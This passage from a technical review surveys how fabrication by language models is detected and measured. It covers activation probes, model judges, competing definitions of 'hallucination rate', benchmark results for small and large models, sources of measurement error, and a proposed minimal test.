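| Trivia answers | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training on the medical replies or the mathematics problems, so these results are good evidence that the probes can transfer to new tasks. On mathematics, the simple probe did no better than semantic entropy, but it needs only one reply and almost no extra computation.

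A probe with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many mistakes. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the real details in long factual replies, the stronger probe caught 68% of the invented ones. In a reply with 20 invented details and 80 real ones, it would catch about 14 of the invented details and wrongly flag eight real ones. Obeso and colleagues also had the software abstain partway through a reply when the probe's score was high. Reducing hallucinations substantially this way also lost about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for everyday use.

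Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in Claude's labels. A probe for invented details can also miss false connections between real ones, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku crediting Andrej Karpathy with a real paper he did not write.

Training data for probes is expensive, so it helps if a probe trained on one kind of text also works on others. Probes trained on long replies did nearly as well on trivia as those trained on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia lost about 0.10 in AUROC on long replies. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. A user could therefore run a commercial model's reply through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, possibly because text from larger models contains true facts that the checking model hasn't learned.

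Tan and colleagues found that probes also catch some self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe had an AUROC of about 0.79 on these errors when trained on the same question set and about 0.73 when trained on another. Adding a second probe that used the activations of Qwen2.5 14B raised these figures to about 0.86 and 0.82. The second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Even a 3-billion-parameter second model slightly improved detection for Qwen2.5 7B.

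Probes can also avoid much of the computation that sampling requires. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains them to predict the semantic entropy of a model's answers from its activations, so the user doesn't have to generate several answers. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes are somewhat less accurate than sampling. Because they learn to predict disagreement between answers, they should still give a low score to a mistake that the model always repeats.

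*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of questions and tasks, using Llama and Qwen models. The best-performing detectors had more access to the model, but extra access did not reliably improve detection. The best detector varied with the task and the model, so users should test a detector on the intended model and kind of text before relying on it.

### Using a second model as a judge

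Researchers often have a large model mark replies as true or false, because human labelling is slow and expensive. Ricco and colleagues checked 1,000 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts against human labels, and 87.9% matched. Two human annotators who labelled 200 of the same answers agreed on 94%. Some disagreement is therefore inevitable, but Claude's verdicts differed from the human labels about twice as often as the two annotators' labels differed from each other.

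The agreement rate also depends on how fine the distinctions are. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper commercial models, to classify faulty fields in references as partly right, copied from another paper or made up. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 80.4% of 521 fields. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model was given only the difficult cases, because simple matching rules had already settled 93.6% of the fields in the main test.

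Weaker judges can do much worse. Monperrus gave five commercial models a list of known false statements about himself and asked which ones appeared in a biography. He scored the models by F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model found.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 |
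| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.93 |

About three-quarters of the errors that GPT-4o mini reported were not in the biography, and it missed about two-thirds of the errors that were. This task was easier than detecting a new fabrication, because GPT-4o mini only had to match the text against a list, while a judge without one has to know the facts or look them up. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label all the answers in *OpenHalDet*. They gave it reference answers, which should help, but Monperrus's result is a reason to check its labels by hand.

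Kletz, Mitrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, asked five small open models to locate the factual errors in a text. Combining the models' answers by vote gave promising results, but a hand-selected set of examples remained difficult.

A small model can also judge its own answers. Tan and colleagues asked their four models whether the answer they had just given was true and used the probability of "True" as a score. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. On self-consistent errors, the score usually did better than semantic entropy but worse than a probe.

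## How fabrication is measured in evaluations

After a checker has marked every answer, the formula that turns the marks into a score can change which model looks best. Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 60 | 500 |
| Wrong | 850 | 240 | 450 |
| Declined | 50 | 700 | 50 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 10% | 6% | 50% |
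| Wrong ÷ all questions | 85% | 24% | 45% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 89.5% | 80% | 47.4% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 94.4% | 25.5% | 90% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −75 | −18 | +5 |

Model B declines most questions, so it has the lowest accuracy but also makes the fewest false statements. Model C is the most accurate, both across all questions and across only those it answers. But when C lacks an answer, it nearly always guesses.

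Researchers have used the term "hallucination rate" for three of these measures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Bang and colleagues divide it by the number of questions attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide it by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Model C, which gets half the questions right, could therefore have a reported rate of 90% on the third measure.

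Jackson and colleagues use right minus wrong as their main score. It can be calculated from the accuracy a and their hallucination rate h:

net score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

For Model B, this gives 100 × (0.06 − 0.255 × 0.94), or −18. The formula subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If it subtracted more than about 2.1 times as much, B would overtake C. At 3 times as much, for example, B would score −66 and C would score −85.

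A model that declined every question would score zero, ahead of both A and B. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. In practice, all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Short questions about facts and people

In the simplest tests, each question has a single fact as its answer. On SimpleQA Verified, one of these tests, most small models resemble Model A, but the small Jais 3 models decline most questions when they reason at length.

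AA-Omniscience contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of −12 for MiniCPM5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly. Qwen3.5 9B answered twice as many correctly (16%) but scored −53, which implies that it answered about 69% of all questions incorrectly. The scores differ mostly because Qwen3.5 9B answered far more often. When they answered, MiniCPM5-2B was wrong about 70% of the time and Qwen3.5 9B about 80%.

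In May 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. It declines most questions, while other models below 2 billion parameters usually guess (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The low rate therefore reflects caution and is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so scores from before October 2026 are not comparable with later ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with a net score of 54.

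OpenAI uses PersonQA to test models on publicly available facts about people. Its questions are more like a request for an author biography than general trivia questions are, but they are about real people, so the test can't show whether a model would accept an invented person.

### Things that do not exist, and several tasks at once

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues tested the same models on 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer, and questions about nearly 10,000 invented animals, medicines, businesses and other things. The table shows the results for the six small models, all released in 2024. The third column is calculated from the published rates.

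| Model (parameters) | Short questions declined | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of all short questions | Unsupported claims in long answers | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83% | 48% | 8% | 55% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 23% | 76% | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 14% | 85% | 73% | 55% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 16% | 78% | 66% | 47% | 30% |
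| Mistral (7 billion) | 8% | 81% | 75% | 61% | 86% |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 1% | 76% | 75% | 62% | 83% |

Llama 3.1 rarely describes an invented thing as real and makes few false statements on short questions, but in long answers it does no better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A model's low rate of false statements on short questions is therefore a poor predictor of how accurately it will write an article.

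Many of Llama's refusals on the short questions were probably justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model can't retain everything in its training data. Bang and colleagues call the refusals "false refusals" because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia. When Llama did answer, it was right about half the time, compared with 15% to 25% for the other five models.

The rate for invented things also depends on how the researchers invent them. They made one set by recombining real names of species and medicines, producing names such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and used language models to make up businesses, events and products for the other. Qwen2.5 14B treated 48% of the recombined names as real but only 11% of the others, and the table's 30% is the average of the two. A recombined scientific name looks like thousands of real ones, while a made-up restaurant may look unfamiliar. Some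 of the recombined species names may also belong to real species, since the researchers checked them against a database of about 145,000 records, far fewer than the number of known species.

HALoGEN, by Ravichander and colleagues (2025), tests models on nine tasks, including writing code, giving scientific references and summarizing text, each with its own automatic checker. Even the best of the 14 models tested got as many as 86% of individual facts wrong on some tasks. An average over such different tasks would depend mainly on which ones the researchers included.

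### Long text split into claims

A long reply usually mixes true and false claims, so FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a biography into short claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. "Hartwood is an engineer from Leeds" would become one claim about her job and another about her city.

This share, called precision, favours short replies. A model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. A later method called SAFE therefore adds a measure of how much the reply tells the reader, which Bang and colleagues also use:

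- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer, and Bang and colleagues set it at 32. A reply with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 9% and an F1 of 17%. A reply with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 67%. The second reply scores far higher despite its 16 unsupported claims. F1 is a reasonable measure of how informative an encyclopedia article is, but tests for fabrication should also report precision and the number of unsupported claims.

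Automated claim extraction and checking introduces errors. Bang and colleagues used a large Llama model to extract claims and check them against Wikipedia passages, and its final verdicts matched human judgments in 76.8% of cases. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the software retrieves the wrong passage, so small differences in precision between models may reflect measurement error.

### Supplied documents and summaries

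In a grounded test, any detail in a model's answer that is missing from the supplied documents is an invention. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) of the company Kamiwaza AI tested 35 open models this way. Roig filled a database with fictional facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. The database supplied the right answers, so the scoring needed no human or model judge.

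Some questions had answers in the documents. Others were traps that asked about people or things the documents never mentioned, or about details missing from a particular document. The table shows results for prompts of about 32,000 tokens, with each model run at the settings that gave it the best overall accuracy.

| Model (parameters) | Facts in a single document answered correctly | Trap questions given an invented answer |
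|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 83% | 22% |
| Qwen3, July 2025 version (4 billion) | 88% | 26% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 82% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 51% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 15% | 47% |
| Qwen3, original version (4 billion) | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 90% | 53% |
| GLM 4.5 (over 300 billion) | 98% | 2% |

The two columns measure different abilities. Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts but invented answers to more than half the trap questions. A company that tested it only on questions with answers in the documents would miss the invented answers.

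Longer prompts usually increased fabrication. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B invented answers to 57% of the trap questions. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%, so it had not simply become more reliable.

Many developers set the temperature to zero in the hope of more factual answers. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Roig found that a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, so zero had no clear advantage. With long prompts, a temperature of zero also made some models much more likely to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit.

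Summarization tests are also grounded, but they are easier for the model because a summary can leave out anything the document doesn't say. Trap questions are about that missing information, so a model could do well on summaries and still invent answers to them. For summaries, Bang and colleagues recommend a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. They also recommend FaithEval, which includes documents that contradict themselves or contain false statements.

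Summary scores also need a clear unit. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of 20 claims each, and five of the summaries contain one invented claim each. The fabrication rate is 50% if the unit is a summary and 2.5% if it is a claim.

### Do smaller models fabricate more?

Small models lack the answer more often than large ones, but how often they then guess depends heavily on training.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are fairly clean to compare because OpenAI describes nearly the same training for both. They have 21 and 117 billion parameters, so neither counts as small here. The last three rows are calculated from OpenAI's published rates.

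| | SimpleQA, 20b | SimpleQA, 120b | PersonQA, 20b | PersonQA, 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.7% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| Wrong | 91.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 49.1% |
| Neither | 1.9% | 5.0% | 31.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrong ÷ not right | 98.0% | 94.0% | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 | −85 | −61 | −38 | −19 |

On SimpleQA, the smaller model does worse than the larger one on every measure. On PersonQA, which asks about people, the smaller model is more likely than the larger one to decline to answer when it doesn't give the right answer. But it gets so many fewer questions right that it still gives more wrong answers overall.

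In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared two models of similar size and knowledge. They picked random entries from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for a 200-word overview of each that included three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Software first checked whether the reply resembled a real description of the subject, then checked the three facts.

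| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply resembled the real description | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Reply described something else | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |

The 38.8% measures only whether a reply matched the right subject, and a matching reply could still contain false facts. But the published error rates imply that Llama got about 18% of the requested facts right and Gemma about 19%, so their factual knowledge seems about equal. Gemma fabricated almost twice as often because it hardly ever declined to answer. The first check agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time, but random checking errors can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 30% and 59%.

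A single model's abstention rate also varies between tests, so its rate on one poorly predicts its rate on another. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave a right or wrong answer to all but 2% of SimpleQA questions, yet declined 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

Larger models in the same family do not always fabricate less. In *HalluLens*, the share of invented things treated as real fell from 49% to 30% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but was about 40% for both the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For Llama 3.1, it was 13% at 8 billion parameters, 24% at 70 billion and 7% at 405 billion. For Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, it was 41%, so training can matter a great deal even between models of the same size.

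Larger Qwen3.5 models score higher on AA-Omniscience. The 9-billion-parameter version scored −53, and Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports −42 for the 27-billion-parameter version and −30 for the 397-billion-parameter version. But MiniCPM5-2B scored higher than all three, at −12, because it declined to answer more often.

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. The results only partly support this. The median rate on trap questions was 41% for the 12 small models and 21% for the 23 larger ones. Nine of the larger models but none of the small ones had rates below 20%. Roig's best family, GLM, had no small models in the test, so its success could come from size as well as training. The strongest evidence that training matters is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose rate fell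 from 57% to 26% between versions of the same size.

### What can make a measured rate misleading

**Leaked questions.** A model that saw a test's answers in training will appear to know more and fabricate less. Bang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for each evaluation, and Roig can generate new documents. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, which gives no sign of widespread leakage. A single model could still have trained on the public questions without noticeably changing the average.

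Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatically generated answers in their answer key and found that 2.8% were wrong. Such errors hardly change the measured error rate of a model that gets 80% of its answers wrong, but they could account for much of the measured error rate of a model that is nearly always right.

When a model is used as a judge, its mistakes can greatly inflate the measured fabrication rate if fabrication is rare. The *HalluLens* judge was 95.56% accurate at deciding whether short answers were hallucinations. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers. If 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will count about 773 as wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it will count about 63, which is about three times the true number.

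Hedged answers are particularly hard to grade. In one example from the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a model is asked who proposed a philosophical thought experiment. It says it doesn't know but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is correct. Under the instructions, this counts as declining to answer. A grader that searched for the right name would mark it correct, and if neither name were right, a grader that ignored the hedge might mark it wrong. A separate category for hedged answers would avoid this inconsistency.

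If a prompt asks for "five references" or "one sentence" and doesn't allow "I don't know", the evaluation measures what the model does under pressure to answer. That may be the right thing to measure, since many users write such prompts. But the resulting fabrication rate can't be compared with one from AA-Omniscience, whose prompt encourages models to say when they don't know.

**Too few questions.** For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the approximate 95% margin of error is

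1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a measured fabrication rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 3 points with 1,000. The usual formula is unreliable when the observed rate is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. A model that fabricates nothing in 30 attempts could still have a true rate of nearly 10%.

Asking a model 30 different questions gives a better measurement than asking it one question 30 times, because a model often repeats the same mistake, as it does in Fermi estimation. Errors within one biography are also correlated, since a model that doesn't know the subject will probably get many claims wrong. Results vary somewhat even in large tests. In Roig's study, one large Qwen3 model invented answers to 24.0% of the trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware.

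### A minimal test for one small model

The following test is a proposal based on these problems, not an established standard. Its few hundred prompts can run on an ordinary computer and are enough to find large weaknesses. Each task includes prompts that the model should be able to answer, so that it can't do well by declining everything.

| Task | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50 sets of notes to turn into blog posts without adding facts; 50 requests for short biographies, half of well-documented people and half of invented ones | Names, dates, figures, quotations and sources missing from the notes; invented people treated as real; real people the model declined to describe |
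| References | 100 topics, half broad and half narrow, with a request for up to three papers on each | Papers that don't exist; real papers with wrong details; topics with no references |
| Estimation | 100 Fermi problems, with a request for inputs, a final estimate and a 90% range | Error in powers of ten; ranges that miss the answer; guesses presented as facts; sources that don't exist |
| Arithmetic | 50 complete word problems and 50 with a necessary number removed | Wrong results; invented numbers; complete problems the model called incomplete |

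1. Record the exact model file, quantization, chat template, temperature, thinking setting and length limit. Any of these can change the results, as the two thinking settings of Jais 3 show. Turn off web search and other tools.
2. Write new prompts and check the answer keys by hand before running the model. For the invented people, search for each name together with the stated job and employer.
3. Run every prompt twice, once as an ordinary user might write it and once with a sentence saying that "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer. The difference shows how much a simple instruction helps.
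4. Mark answers as right, wrong, hedged or declined. For blog posts, mark each added detail separately. Look up every reference by its exact title, then compare the authors, year and DOI with the record.
5. Have a second person mark at least 50 replies without seeing the first person's marks. If they often disagree, rewrite the marking rules and start again.
6. Report the counts for each task and each version of the prompt, along with the number of prompts. Don't combine the tasks into one score, because a wrong sum and an invented expert are different failures.

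In the references task, the margin of error should be based on the 100 topics rather than the number of papers, since the papers a model suggests on one topic are related. A simple way to do this is to measure the share of topics with at least one invented paper. With 100 topics, the test could distinguish a model that invents papers on 20% of topics from one that does so on 60%, but not reliably from one that does so on 25%.
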